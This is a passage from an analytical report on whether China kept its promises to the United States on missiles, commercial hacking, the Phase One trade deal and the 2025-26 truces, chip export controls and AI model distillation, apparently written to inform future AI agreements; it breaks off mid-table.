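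The CIA at first reported that China appeared to be keeping the promise, but it dropped that judgment in 2001. Its director, George Tenet, warned in 2003 that Chinese firms "may be backing away" from the promise. Still, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and is usually critical of Beijing, reported in 2026 that public sources show no sign of direct Chinese help to Iran's nuclear weapons program over the past two decades.

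China may have given up little by ending this trade. Chinese officials had already told the Americans that they would not transfer the conversion plant, ostensibly because Iran couldn't pay, and Iran was turning to Russia for reactors. Iran had also reportedly received the plant's blueprint before China canceled the deal.

### The missile pledge of November 2000

On 21 November 2000, China made its broadest promise on missiles. According to the text reproduced by the Acronym Institute, it pledged not to assist "in any way, any country" in developing ballistic missiles that can deliver nuclear weapons, as defined by the MTCR's limits on range and payload. It also promised to publish a list of controlled missile parts and technology "at an early date" and to enforce its existing controls until then. Beijing had long insisted on its right to sell missile parts, and the State Department's spokesman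 said the promise, if kept, would bring China into the "international nonproliferation mainstream", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. to Skip Sanctions After China Arms Vow*.

In early 2001, a Chinese company reportedly sent 12 shipments of missile components to Pakistan. The United States protested in July and sanctioned the company in September. In October, Chinese officials would not provide "authoritative assurances" that China was fully carrying out the pledge, according to the Arms Control Association (2001).

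China argued that its November 2000 pledge did not cover contracts it had already signed. President George W. Bush's national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, told Beijing in February 2002 to stop "grandfathering" them. The pledge's words "in any way" are hard to reconcile with China's reading, but the United States could have ruled out that reading in advance, as it had in January 1998. President Jiang Zemin promised Defense Secretary William Cohen then that China would not send Iran any more anti-ship cruise missiles, including those already under contract. Cohen said in 2000 that China had kept its promise on shipments, although the CIA reported that Chinese help with producing such missiles in Iran had continued.

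China published the export controls on 25 August 2002, 21 months after promising them. This was progress, since a government can hardly prosecute a company for exporting controlled items without a list of what is controlled. But unlike the MTCR guidelines, the regulations contained no strong presumption against exporting complete missiles. The United States welcomed the regulations but kept its sanctions in place.

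Enforcement has been the main weakness since then. The best-known case is Li Fangwei, a Chinese trader also called Karl Lee. In *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2019), the U.S. State Department described him as the most important overseas supplier to Iran's missile program. The United States imposed sanctions on Li or his companies 14 times between 2004 and 2014, by Kan's count, and offered $5 million for information leading to his arrest. The department said Beijing had taken no action to stop the trade.

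The U.S. State Department (2023) formally found that China had "failed to adhere" to its 2000 pledge. The department generally reserves the word "violation" for legal obligations. It reported that most of the cases it had raised with Beijing in 2022 remained unresolved. That year it imposed missile sanctions on parts of China's two main state-owned aerospace corporations and on a state-owned arms exporter, so the problem is not limited to private traders. The department also announced that later editions of its report would no longer cover the pledge, for reasons given in a classified annex. The lack of a finding in 2024 and 2025 therefore does not mean that China had begun to comply.

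The trade continued in 2026. In April the State Department reported that entities in China were the primary source of a range of goods and technology for Iran's ballistic missiles. According to a Telegraph story summarized by Iran Watch (2026), by the end of that month four Iranian ships believed to be carrying sodium perchlorate, which is used to make missile propellant, had reached Iran from a Chinese port during Iran's war with the United States and Israel. On 8 May, five days before Trump arrived in Beijing, his administration sanctioned several more China-based suppliers to Iran's military (Iran Watch, *Disrupting Iran's Overseas Military Procurement Networks*, 2026).

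How far such sales break the pledge depends on how responsible a government is for its companies' conduct. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, accepted in 2017 that the Chinese state might not be directing the transfers. But he said it had not devoted enough effort to stopping them, and that after 20 years, "over time it becomes a choice". Beijing could argue that it promised only not to assist missile programs itself. Van Diepen's view is more convincing, because China promised export controls in 2000, and export controls exist to restrain companies. A promise to report incidents at private AI companies would raise the same question of government responsibility.

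### The American half of the bargains

The main American reward was letting China launch American satellites. Washington began allowing this in 1988, and the launches earned China money and prestige. After the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989, exporting the satellites to China also required a presidential waiver.

In the 2000 deal, the United States waived sanctions for past transfers to Pakistan and Iran, but not future ones (Washington File, *Excerpts of Boucher Statement*, 2000). It also agreed to resume processing satellite license applications and to discuss extending an agreement on space launches. It delivered the waiver, but the other two commitments produced little. The United States had not promised to approve the applications, and the launch agreement expired at the end of 2001.

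By then Congress had made the reward harder to deliver. In 1998 it moved satellites back to the Munitions List, under the same controls as arms. Another law, the Helms Amendment, treats all Chinese government activity in missiles, electronics, space and military aircraft as one "person", so the September 2001 sanctions on a single company stopped satellite exports to the whole country. The last presidential waiver dates from 1998, and China had no commercial satellite launches between 2000 and late 2003, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003).

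China's early breach of the pledge gave Washington a fair reason for the 2001 sanctions. But the ban on satellite exports to China outlasted any particular offense, and Congress kept it even when the defense act for 2013 relaxed satellite controls for most other countries. Beijing could no longer expect to regain those exports by behaving better, so the United States had less to withdraw when Chinese companies misbehaved.

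Washington also avoided penalties that would have hurt Americans. After it sanctioned the Chinese state arms company NORINCO in 2003, the Helms Amendment could have blocked an estimated $12 billion of imports from other Chinese producers. The Bush administration repeatedly waived the import ban on those other producers and made the waiver permanent in 2007.

The nuclear bargain went better for both sides. In January 1998 President Bill Clinton certified China's nonproliferation policy to Congress, which let a 1985 civil nuclear agreement take effect. In 2006 Westinghouse won a deal to build four reactors in China, and the two governments renewed the agreement in 2015. China may have kept its nuclear promises better because it continued to receive something for them. But governments can also control reactor sales much more easily than small shipments of metal and chemicals.

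### Did China learn restraint or respond to pressure?

One explanation for the change in China's conduct is that its leaders came to see the spread of these weapons as dangerous to China itself. Evan Medeiros gives a version of this explanation in his book *Reluctant Restraint*. His earlier thesis, *Integrating a rising power into global nonproliferation regimes* (2002), describes a gradual change over two decades, with some missile assistance continuing. It includes a case study of China's arms control specialists, who could argue for restraint from within.

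Another explanation is that Beijing conceded only what American pressure forced it to. Kan (1996) wrote in *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* that China had joined parts of the international system in response to "U.S. and other pressures". This overlaps with Medeiros's view, since he also credits American diplomacy with a significant role in shaping China's recognition of the dangers, according to the Rising Powers Initiative's summary of *Reluctant Restraint*. But the two explanations have different implications for what China would do if the pressure stopped.

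The timing suggests that China tightened its export controls in response to American pressure. It issued nuclear export rules seven weeks before the 1997 summit and more rules less than two weeks before the 1998 summit. It issued missile controls in August 2002 and biological controls that October, both before Jiang's visit to Bush's ranch in Texas. Kan concludes that Beijing treated nonproliferation more as part of its relationship with Washington than as a commitment to international standards. The summits may only have affected when China issued rules it was already drafting, but Chinese officials also openly used their restraint as leverage over American arms sales to Taiwan. In July 2000 they reportedly warned that missile exports would continue if the United States gave Taiwan missile defenses. In 2002 an unnamed foreign ministry official called American arms sales to Taiwan "also a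 kind of proliferation".

Sanctions seem to have changed some companies' behavior too. By 2006 NORINCO and other firms under sanctions were seeking American training in export controls, and several set up internal compliance programs. But in 2011 NORINCO and two other companies tried to sell $200 million of arms to Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya, despite United Nations sanctions.

China's nuclear restraint probably lasted partly because its interests changed. Pressure alone does not easily explain it, since relations with Washington worsened sharply after 2018, yet American officials do not report that the Chinese government resumed helping foreign nuclear weapons programs. A 1983 American intelligence estimate found that China had begun selling nuclear materials mainly to earn hard currency, and a much richer China no longer needed the money. It also had more to lose from nuclear-armed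 neighbors and from instability in the Middle East, which supplied about half of its oil imports by the 2010s.

China's nuclear record therefore looks more like the result of learning and changed interests, while its missile record looks more like bargaining. Beijing made missile promises when it wanted sanctions lifted or a successful summit, interpreted them narrowly, and made little effort to enforce them against its own companies.

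## Did the 2015 agreement on commercial hacking work?

In September 2015, China made another promise at a summit under threat of American sanctions, this time about commercial hacking. Chinese intrusions into American companies fell sharply, but mostly before the two presidents announced the deal. The drop made the agreement look successful for about two years, but by the end of 2018 American officials were publicly accusing China of breaking it.

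### The promise and its gaps

Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced the agreement at the White House on 25 September 2015. It was a political commitment, and each government published its own text. In the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015), both governments agree not to steal intellectual property by hacking, or "knowingly support" others who do, in order to give companies a competitive advantage. The ban also covers trade secrets and confidential business data.

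To prove a breach, an accuser has to show that a government carried out a theft or knowingly supported it, and that it meant to help companies compete. *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (The American Presidency Project, 2015) records that Xi told Obama he could not guarantee the behavior of 1.3 billion people, and that Obama said he understood.

The agreement did not forbid spying for the state's own purposes. Chinese hackers had recently taken 22 million records from the US government's personnel office, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* (2016), and they could do so again without breaking the agreement. *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm* (Burke, 2021) points out that neither president explained where national security ended and commerce began. Many technologies have both civilian and military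 uses, so Beijing could say that hackers had stolen a design for the army.

The promise required little change from the United States, because Obama said that his government did not spy for commercial gain. Documents leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden in 2013 had shown American agencies spying on foreign companies, but officials denied passing the results to American firms. China made a concession by accepting the distinction between commercial and other spying, which Burke notes no Chinese leader had done before. But the concession was small, because China did not admit to any earlier theft, as an article in The Cipher Brief observes.

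The two governments also agreed to set up a hotline, hold ministerial talks twice a year and help with each other's investigations. The talks took place on schedule through December 2016. In August 2016, China's Ministry of Public Security reported that the hotline was running, according to Segal's *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later*.

### The pressure on Beijing

In February 2013 the American security company Mandiant traced years of theft from companies to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. In May 2014 the US Justice Department indicted five of the unit's officers for stealing from Westinghouse, U.S. Steel and others, the first time it had charged a foreign government's personnel with commercial hacking.

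In April 2015 Obama issued an order allowing sanctions on people and companies involved in such theft, and by late August newspapers were reporting that he might use it against China. On 16 September he called the theft "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*.

Sanctions would have overshadowed Xi's first summit in Washington. *A New Old Threat*, by Segal and Laskai, says Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, one of the Communist Party's highest officials, to negotiate. The United States did not impose the sanctions, but Obama said after the deal that he would keep using "whatever other tools we have".

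### What FireEye counted

The main evidence on Chinese behavior comes from FireEye, an American security company that had bought Mandiant. *Redline Drawn* (2016) reviewed the activity of 72 groups that FireEye suspected of operating from China or serving the Chinese state. It drew on the company's investigations and its monitoring of customers' networks from early 2013 to mid-2016. In that time the groups got into 262 networks, 182 of them at American organizations.

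| Month | Active intrusions | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| February 2013 | About 60 | Mandiant exposed Unit 61398 |
| September 2013 | Just over 70 | Activity peaked |
| December 2014 | About 35 | Seven months had passed since the first indictments |
| August 2015 | About 15 | Newspapers reported possible sanctions |
| September 2015 | About 10 | Obama and Xi announced the agreement |
| May 2016 | About 3 | The data ended |

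Most of these numbers are readings from FireEye's chart, and the last four come from *2015 U.S.–China Cyber Agreement* (Chua 2017), a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School. The chart covers victims in all countries, but commentators often apply it to American victims alone. For example, a FireEye analyst writing in The Cipher Brief said the study covered 182 American cases, then described a fall from more than 60 operations in 2013 to just over 30 by early 2015 and a handful after the deal.

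The monthly numbers add up to far more than 262, so FireEye evidently counted an intrusion once for each month it lasted. Part of the fall may therefore come from victims removing intruders who were already in their networks. Companies also often discover a break-in months after it starts, so the counts for the last few months may be too low.

Thirteen of the groups still broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. In April and May 2016, three of them entered the networks of four firms involved in making semiconductors, though FireEye saw no theft. At an American technology company, another group collected data about navigation software and packed it into files, apparently to send out. Navigation software has military uses, so stealing the data might not have broken the promise.

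### Did the agreement cause the fall?

About nine-tenths of the fall in hacking from its peak had already happened when the presidents announced the deal, and whatever caused that fall might also have caused the rest. The FireEye analyst in The Cipher Brief concluded that China had agreed to stop operations it no longer wanted, and that the agreement "locked in" an existing trend. If so, this was the kind of easy promise that Downs and colleagues warned about.

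Chua gives the agreement more credit. Active intrusions fell by 57% between December 2014 and August 2015 and by 70% between September 2015 and May 2016, and the monthly numbers also became steadier. This is weak evidence, because the 70% drop is only seven intrusions, and monthly counts of about ten can't vary as much as higher ones.

The lack of a rebound is better evidence that the agreement mattered. Hackers could have returned once Xi was home. But Porter (2017), who was FireEye's chief intelligence strategist, reports in *Private Sector Cyber Intelligence Could Be Key to Workable Cyber Arms Control* that the drop had persisted in June 2017, even for genetic research, a priority in China's five-year plan.

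The timing of the decline fits the threat of punishment better than it fits the agreement. Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reports that the decline began in earnest around the time of the first indictments and was steepest in the summer of 2015. The threat also explains why some groups turned to countries that were not threatening sanctions. Segal reports that the Russian security company Kaspersky found that Chinese hacking of Russia's defense, nuclear and aviation industries nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016. But the last drop before the summit may have been temporary, because FireEye thinks Beijing may have wanted to avoid bad publicity during the visit.

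Xi's army reform and anti-corruption campaign probably also helped. Some army hackers seem to have worked for companies on the side. The 2014 indictment alleges that a state-owned enterprise hired Unit 61398 to build a secret database of corporate intelligence. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told MIT Technology Review that China was keeping the agreement because it wanted to modernize the army and reduce corruption.

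This explains the slow decline better than the sudden drop in 2015, because most of that drop came before the army's new cyber branch was created on 31 December. FireEye also found no coordinated change among the groups, which counts against the idea that Beijing ordered all its hackers to obey the agreement. One group apparently stopped attacking organizations in the United States, while another went on breaking into chemical companies with the same tools.

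Public exposure alone seems to have done little to reduce the hacking, since activity peaked seven months after Mandiant's report. When another report described one group's favorite tools in late 2014, the group replaced many of them and kept hacking. Publicity probably mattered mostly because it gave Washington political support for the indictments.

FireEye's chart would look much the same if the hackers had just become better at hiding, so that explanation is harder to rule out. Porter accepts that the company may have missed some activity, but doubts that theft on the old scale could have escaped every victim and every security firm. In 2016 the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the CIA also reported less Chinese hacking. The fall was probably real, but the remaining hackers may have become harder to catch. Segal and Laskai suggest that Beijing was already moving espionage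 from easily detected army units to more skilled hackers at the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. Recorded Future (2023), a security company, likewise describes a shift toward stealth, which it links to military restructuring and public exposure.

### The accusations of 2017 and 2018

In November 2017, American prosecutors charged three Chinese nationals at the security company Boyusec with hacking Moody's Analytics, Siemens and the navigation company Trimble for commercial advantage. The following spring, the US Trade Representative accused China of violating the 2015 agreement. But in July the State Department said only that it was "monitoring" China's adherence (Mitchell 2018, *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*). Lewis of CSIS said that month that "most people think it's holding", but that the trade war could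 break it (Mitchell 2018, *CSIS' Lewis*).

By November, intelligence agencies were making the accusation too. Asked whether China was violating the agreement, Rob Joyce of the NSA answered, "We think they are", but added that attacks had dropped "dramatically" since 2015. China's foreign ministry said the accusations had no factual basis, according to the South China Morning Post's *Is China violating anti-hacking agreement with the US?*. Both of Joyce's statements can be true because the agreement banned this kind of theft altogether, so even a reduced amount would violate it.

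On 20 December 2018 the Justice Department announced charges against two members of a hacking group called APT10, who had allegedly worked with China's Ministry of State Security. The group broke into managed service providers, which run other companies' computer systems, and used them to reach those companies' networks. The campaign ran from around 2014 into 2018 and reached victims in at least 12 countries, according to the department's *Two Chinese Hackers Associated With The Ministry Of State Security Charged*. One such break-in can expose many companies, so a count of intrusions, such as FireEye's, may understate how much hackers are stealing.

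Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein said the hacking violated China's 2015 commitment, and Britain's foreign secretary, Jeremy Hunt, said it broke similar promises to Britain and the G20, according to The Jakarta Post (2018). No court has tested these allegations. The department's summary does not date the individual thefts, so it is unclear how many took place after September 2015.

The evidence of a commercial purpose is also indirect. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*, Rosenstein notes that many of the victims worked in industries that China's "Made in China 2025" plan promotes. An intelligence service could want their data for other reasons, but national security does not easily explain an interest in a mining company and a car parts supplier. China probably broke the promise, but the public evidence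 does not prove it.

By then the two countries were in a trade war. The United States had imposed tariffs on about $250 billion of Chinese goods between July and September 2018, according to the law firm Thompson Hine (2018). It was also restricting Chinese investment in technology, and Segal and Laskai think Chinese officials may have seen little left to gain from honoring the agreement. Chinese officials could also point to American promises from the same 2015 summit, such as encouraging exports of civilian technology to China. But the trade war can't explain why the hacking resumed, because the Boyusec charges and the Trade Representative's accusation came before the first of these tariffs, and APT10's campaign had begun even earlier.

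Burke judged in 2021 that the agreement had eroded. Xi may have seen it as a personal commitment to Obama that expired when Donald Trump took office. Burke also thinks Washington helped blur the line between commercial and security spying, because the Trump administration began to treat economic security as part of national security. Neither government seems to have formally renounced the agreement, but by 2025 and 2026 it had little bearing on the main disputes. American officials were most worried about Chinese intrusions into telephone networks and infrastructure, which the agreement had never covered, and about distillation of American AI models, which it only arguably covers.

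### Security companies as monitors

The agreement had no inspectors, so companies like FireEye became its unofficial monitors. In June 2016 a senior American official told Reuters that the government would take FireEye's report into account in its own assessment. Porter argues that by showing the general decline, private firms may have kept a few ambiguous incidents from dominating the debate in the United States. These firms can also publish their findings without waiting for a government to decide whether an accusation is convenient, which took eight years in the case of the M-11 missiles.

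Their view is incomplete, though. FireEye's customers included more than half of the Fortune 500 list of the largest American companies, but hackers could have turned to firms that don't pay for security services. According to Porter, security companies disagree much more about an attack's purpose than about which country is behind it, and whether an attack broke the 2015 promise depends on its purpose. Security companies also have a commercial interest in frightening customers, although in this case FireEye reported good news. It even blamed the decline in Chinese activity when it laid off about 10% of its staff in August 2016.

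A monitor is also more useful if both sides trust it. China's foreign ministry called the accusations in Mandiant's 2013 report "irresponsible and unprofessional". Kaspersky's findings were harder to dismiss as American propaganda. FireEye examined only Chinese groups, so its study doesn't show whether the United States kept its side of the agreement. Even with good evidence, governments must decide what counts as a breach and how to respond, and in 2018 American agencies gave different answers for months. Monitors of an AI agreement would face the same limits and would probably have less access to evidence.

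### Xi's remark on the Spratly Islands

At the press conference with Obama, Xi also spoke about the Spratly Islands, which China calls the Nansha Islands. Several countries claim them, and China was building artificial islands on reefs there. Xi said the construction did not target any country and that "China does not intend to pursue militarization". Xinhua reported the remark in *China not to pursue militarization of Nansha Islands in South China Sea* (2015), and a Reuters story in Stabroek News (2015) reported it as a denial of any plan for military strongholds.

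Over the next few years, China completed long runways, aircraft hangars and radar stations on Fiery Cross, Subi and Mischief reefs. In 2018 American media reported that it had placed anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles on them. In 2022 Admiral John Aquilino, who commanded American forces in the region, said China had fully militarized at least three of the islands.

Xi had promised very little, although many Americans regard this as a broken promise. He stated an intention, which a government can change without breaking its word, and he did not define "militarization". Chinese officials later described the weapons as necessary for self-defense. China's official list of 49 outcomes from the visit includes film distribution and the ivory trade but not the islands. Obama expressed concern about the islands but did not announce an agreement or threaten a penalty.

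Satellites photographed the runways and missile shelters on the islands, so the buildup was easy to detect, but Washington had no agreed rule to judge it by. A written ban on missiles and combat aircraft would have left China much less room to argue that it had kept its word. The promise on hacking was clearer and sanctions were a real possibility, but a breach was much harder to prove.

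## Did the trade and chip deals of 2020 to 2026 hold?

Trade deals are easier to check than the hacking agreement, which banned conduct that takes place in secret. Customs data show how much China buys, and both governments publish their tariffs. Since 2020 the two countries have made one binding trade agreement and a series of short truces. China missed the purchase targets in the binding agreement by a wide margin. Neither government has ended the truce that began in May 2025, but both have taken hostile steps that its published terms did not forbid.

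### What China bought under Phase One

Trump and Vice Premier Liu He signed the Phase One agreement on 15 January 2020, eighteen months into a trade war. Unlike the promises on AI, it was a binding executive agreement. It stated what each side "shall" do and required 60 days' notice to withdraw.

China agreed to raise its purchases of American goods and services above 2017 levels by at least $200 billion in total over 2020 and 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 and China* (2026). Manufactured goods made up $77.7 billion of the promised increase, energy $52.4 billion, services $37.9 billion and farm products $32 billion. The United States halved its tariff on one group of Chinese goods to 7.5% and shelved a planned tariff on another.

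Estimates of what China bought differ slightly. The Congressional Research Service puts it at about 57% of the promised total, or 60% for goods alone. The trade economist Chad Bown told The Diplomat (2022) that it was about 60%. *Initiation of Section 301 Investigation* (2025), a notice from the Office of the US Trade Representative, says China promised more than $535 billion of purchases and fell short by more than $217 billion, so it bought about 59%. That shortfall is larger than the whole promised increase of $200 billion, so by these numbers China would have bought more if it had repeated its 2017 purchases for two years.

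The pandemic partly excuses China's shortfall. It began within weeks of the signing, disrupted shipping and nearly stopped the travel that makes up much of American services exports to China. The agreement required the two sides to consult if an unforeseeable event delayed compliance, but it did not cancel the targets in that case. Bown thinks the $200 billion figure was unrealistic from the start and may have been chosen as a memorable number for Trump's election campaign. Before the signing, problems with Boeing's 737 MAX had already stopped aircraft sales to China, and the trade war's tariffs had reduced car exports.

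But Chinese policy caused some of the shortfall. The Congressional Research Service also blames Beijing's efforts to find other suppliers of food and energy. It says China also rushed shipping containers home from American ports before exporters could refill them, which may have reduced some sales. China broke its purchase promise, but the target was probably out of reach, so the failure is weak evidence of how China would treat a realistic target.

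### Promises about technology

American companies had long complained that Chinese officials made them hand over technology as a condition of doing business in China. USTR's *Economic and Trade Agreement*, the text of the Phase One deal, forbids both governments from demanding this, "formally or informally", in return for licenses or market access. USTR's *Phase One Agreement Technology Transfer Fact Sheet* adds that the ban covers local governments and unwritten practices.

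China again promised to stop forcing companies to transfer technology, a practice it had always denied. Outsiders can rarely tell whether it has stopped, because informal pressure leaves few documents and a company that complains may lose its business in China.

The promises on intellectual property were easier to check, since China could meet many of them by changing its laws. For example, it had to extend drug patents after unreasonable delays, and to stop requiring owners of trade secrets to prove losses before the police could investigate a theft. China amended its patent law in October 2020 and its criminal law that December to make such changes, although a new law doesn't guarantee that courts will apply it. The United States promised little in the intellectual property chapter. In many articles, it only affirms that its existing measures are equivalent to what China promised.

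Other clauses let China comply without giving American companies much. China agreed to review applications from Visa, Mastercard and American Express to operate in its card market, but did not commit to approving them. *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (Harding 2026), an analysis for the conservative Heritage Foundation, reports that Visa still had no license in May 2026, when Trump took a group of American executives to Beijing.

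The agreement's ban on forced technology transfer also applies to Washington. In 2024 Congress passed a law requiring the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or face a ban. Beijing could argue that the law pressures ByteDance to transfer technology through an acquisition, which the agreement forbids. Washington could answer that the law was about ownership and national security, but it would probably not accept the same answer from Beijing.

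### A complaint nearly four years late

USTR opened an investigation into China's compliance on 24 October 2025, almost four years after the purchase period ended and six days before Trump was due to meet Xi. In its notice, USTR alleges that China "appears not to have lived up to its commitments" on intellectual property, technology transfer, agriculture and financial services, but it gives few details except on the purchases. In May 2026 the Congressional Research Service still treated the outcome as open.

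The law firm Baker Botts (2025) points out that the notice does not mention the agreement's process for settling disputes. Under that process, officials have 21 days to resolve a complaint and their deputy ministers have 45. The US Trade Representative and a Chinese vice premier must then meet within 30 days if the complaining side asks. If they fail to agree, the complaining side can take proportionate action. Washington could have started this process in 2022. As with the M-11 missiles, it knew about the shortfall for years before acting.

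Beijing gives the opposite account. The State Council Information Office's *China's Position on Some Issues Concerning China-US Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) states in its chapter headings that China "scrupulously honored" the Phase One agreement and that the United States failed to meet its obligations. But China did not meet its purchase commitments. Neither government seems to have given notice of withdrawal, so the agreement remains formally in force.

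### From Geneva to Busan, 2025

In early 2025 Trump raised tariffs on China, China retaliated, and by mid-April each country had tariffs above 100% on most of the other's goods. On 4 April, China also began requiring licenses to export seven rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets for cars, electronics and weapons. China processes most of the world's supply.

In Geneva on 12 May, the two governments suspended most of these tariffs for 90 days. Each kept a 10% tariff, and China agreed to lift some non-tariff measures announced in early April, according to the law firm White & Case.

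The United States made the first hostile move. On 13 May the Commerce Department warned that anyone using AI chips from the Chinese company Huawei, anywhere in the world, might be breaking American export rules. By the end of the month Washington had also restricted sales of chip-design software to China and said it would revoke some Chinese students' visas. Meanwhile, China was slow to license rare-earth exports. On 30 May Trump wrote that China had "totally violated" the agreement. China's commerce ministry replied on 2 June that the United States had seriously undermined the agreement, citing the chip warning, the software restrictions and the plan to revoke visas.

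The American accusation had more support in the deal's text. China had agreed to "suspend or remove the non-tariff countermeasures taken against the United States", and the White House's *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Stockholm* (2025) repeats that promise. Beijing had announced its rare-earth licenses on the same day as its retaliatory tariffs, which weakens any argument that the licenses applied to every country and were therefore not a countermeasure. The text put no limits on American export controls or visas, so China's complaint was about the spirit of the deal.

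Negotiators repaired the truce in London in June. They agreed that China would approve rare-earth exports and the United States would lift its recent restrictions, including those on design software. Neither government published the full terms. After talks in Stockholm, the two governments renewed the tariff truce for 90 days from 12 August.

Washington moved first again on 29 September, when the Commerce Department extended its export restrictions to any company at least half owned by firms on its main blacklists. The change affected thousands of Chinese subsidiaries. China responded on 9 October with much broader restrictions, adding five rare earths to its controls and saying it would require licenses even for some products made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. Trump then threatened an additional 100% tariff from 1 November.

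Neither the US ownership rule nor China's rare-earth rules clearly broke a published promise, because the Geneva and Stockholm texts covered tariffs and China's earlier countermeasures, not new export controls. Each government could argue that the other's rules went against the London deal, but outsiders can't judge either claim without seeing the deal's terms.

Trump and Xi agreed on a one-year truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. The United States suspended the ownership rule and cut tariffs, while China suspended the October rare-earth rules and promised to buy soybeans. China kept the licensing system it had introduced in April.

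Both governments quickly carried out the commitments that required only an order. USTR (2025) suspended its measures against Chinese shipbuilding for one year from 10 November, and China suspended its own retaliation. A second notice from USTR (2025) extended 178 tariff exemptions to November 2026. In December, USTR concluded that it could penalize China's practices on older types of chips, but proposed a zero tariff until June 2027.

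### Purchases and boards in 2026

The Beijing summit of May 2026 produced more promises. According to the White House list that Harding reproduces, China would buy 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion of farm products a year through 2028, on top of the soybeans. China would also "address U.S. concerns" about rare earth shortages. The two governments agreed to create a Board of Trade for non-sensitive goods and a Board of Investment. According to Harding's summary of the Chinese foreign minister's briefing, the minister mentioned the boards but gave no purchase figures.

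By September, China had kept some of these promises better than others. Bessent said it was meeting its commitment to buy 25 million tonnes of soybeans but falling short on other farm products, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). The White House still wanted rare earth shipments to "return to appropriate levels", according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. Neither "address" nor "appropriate" comes with a number, so Washington would struggle to prove a breach.

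The September summit extended the truce by only two months, from 10 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. Bessent said the two sides were exploring a bigger deal but did not promise one by January. China's commerce ministry said the extension would give both countries more room to assess how they were carrying out their arrangement (The News International, *China says truce extension gives new momentum to US trade talks*, 2026).

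The two governments also made new promises before carrying out the old ones. The White House said China would import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and 2028. The National's *China and US agree to tariff cuts on $30 billion in goods* (2026) reports the tariff cuts as agreed, but The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026) reports only an agreement to discuss them. The second account fits later events better, because the two sides still had no final agreement on the cuts when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, according to BigGo Finance. The White House announced in September that the Board of Trade was in operation, but BigGo Finance dates its first meeting to 13 November.

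### American reversals on AI chips

Export controls on AI chips are mostly unilateral. Washington can tighten or loosen them without breaking a promise to Beijing, and it has done both several times since 2025.

Nvidia designed its H20 chip for the Chinese market, limiting its performance to satisfy the 2023 rules. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a license for the chip, which amounted to a ban. In July it told Nvidia that it would grant licenses. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to the deal on rare-earth magnets. In August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

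In December Trump went further and said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%. The H200 has more than six times the H20's processing power. Under a January 2026 rule, the Commerce Department would review each case instead of presuming it would refuse such exports. The rule also required testing in the United States and capped sales to China at half the volume sold to American customers.

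These reversals made American positions on chip controls less believable. Officials had said the controls protected national security and were not up for negotiation, but then they lifted one in exchange for magnets. Chinese companies also learned that they could lose access to a chip, or regain it, within three months. Beijing had its own reasons not to depend on Nvidia, and in August 2025 it discouraged companies from buying the H20. By May 2026, Washington's permission was no longer enough to sell the H200, and Nvidia was still seeking the Chinese government's approval, according to Harding.

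Washington tightened its chip controls again on 16 November 2026. Chinese AI companies had been using data centers abroad to rent advanced chips that they could not import. The new rule requires licenses for chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Chinese AI company Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to rented chips abroad, according to unnamed sources cited by The Business Times.

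None of the published truce terms forbids such a rule. The Busan deal suspended one American export rule but did not freeze the others, and the Board of Trade excludes sensitive goods. China's best argument would rest on the May summit, where the two countries endorsed "strategic stability" and China's account called on both to "maintain policy continuity", but those words are too vague to restrict chip policy. Still, a government that wanted China to trust its promises on AI would probably have picked a different week for the rule. The meeting went ahead anyway, and the two leaders agreed to maintain the truce, according to BigGo Finance.

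### The dispute over distillation

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A company can send a rival's model many questions and train its own model on the answers, which is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch.

On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. In talks that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. AI companies everywhere do use it, and it is not in itself illegal. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing systems, so a company that uses the outputs this way may be breaking its contract.

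The Chinese government does not appear to have broken any promise to the United States. The AI texts of 2026 do not mention distillation. The 2015 agreement banned hacking that a government carries out or knowingly supports, and the public accusation is against companies. Phase One comes closer to covering distillation, because it required China to make companies liable for stealing trade secrets, including through "electronic intrusions". But an answer that a model gives to a customer is hardly a secret, and asking a model questions isn't an intrusion in the usual sense. The case would be stronger if a company had used stolen passwords or broken into a developer's servers. Even then, China promised to have and enforce laws against such theft, so Washington would have to show that China had refused to do so.

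The dispute also concerns how much American technology contributes to Chinese progress. An unnamed American official told Reuters in November that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the two governments want to limit the practice, they will need a new commitment on which uses of another company's model are allowed.

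### How short deals behave

Trump and Xi's governments have renewed or replaced each truce before it expired, even after serious disputes.

| Truce | Planned length | Main friction | What happened next |
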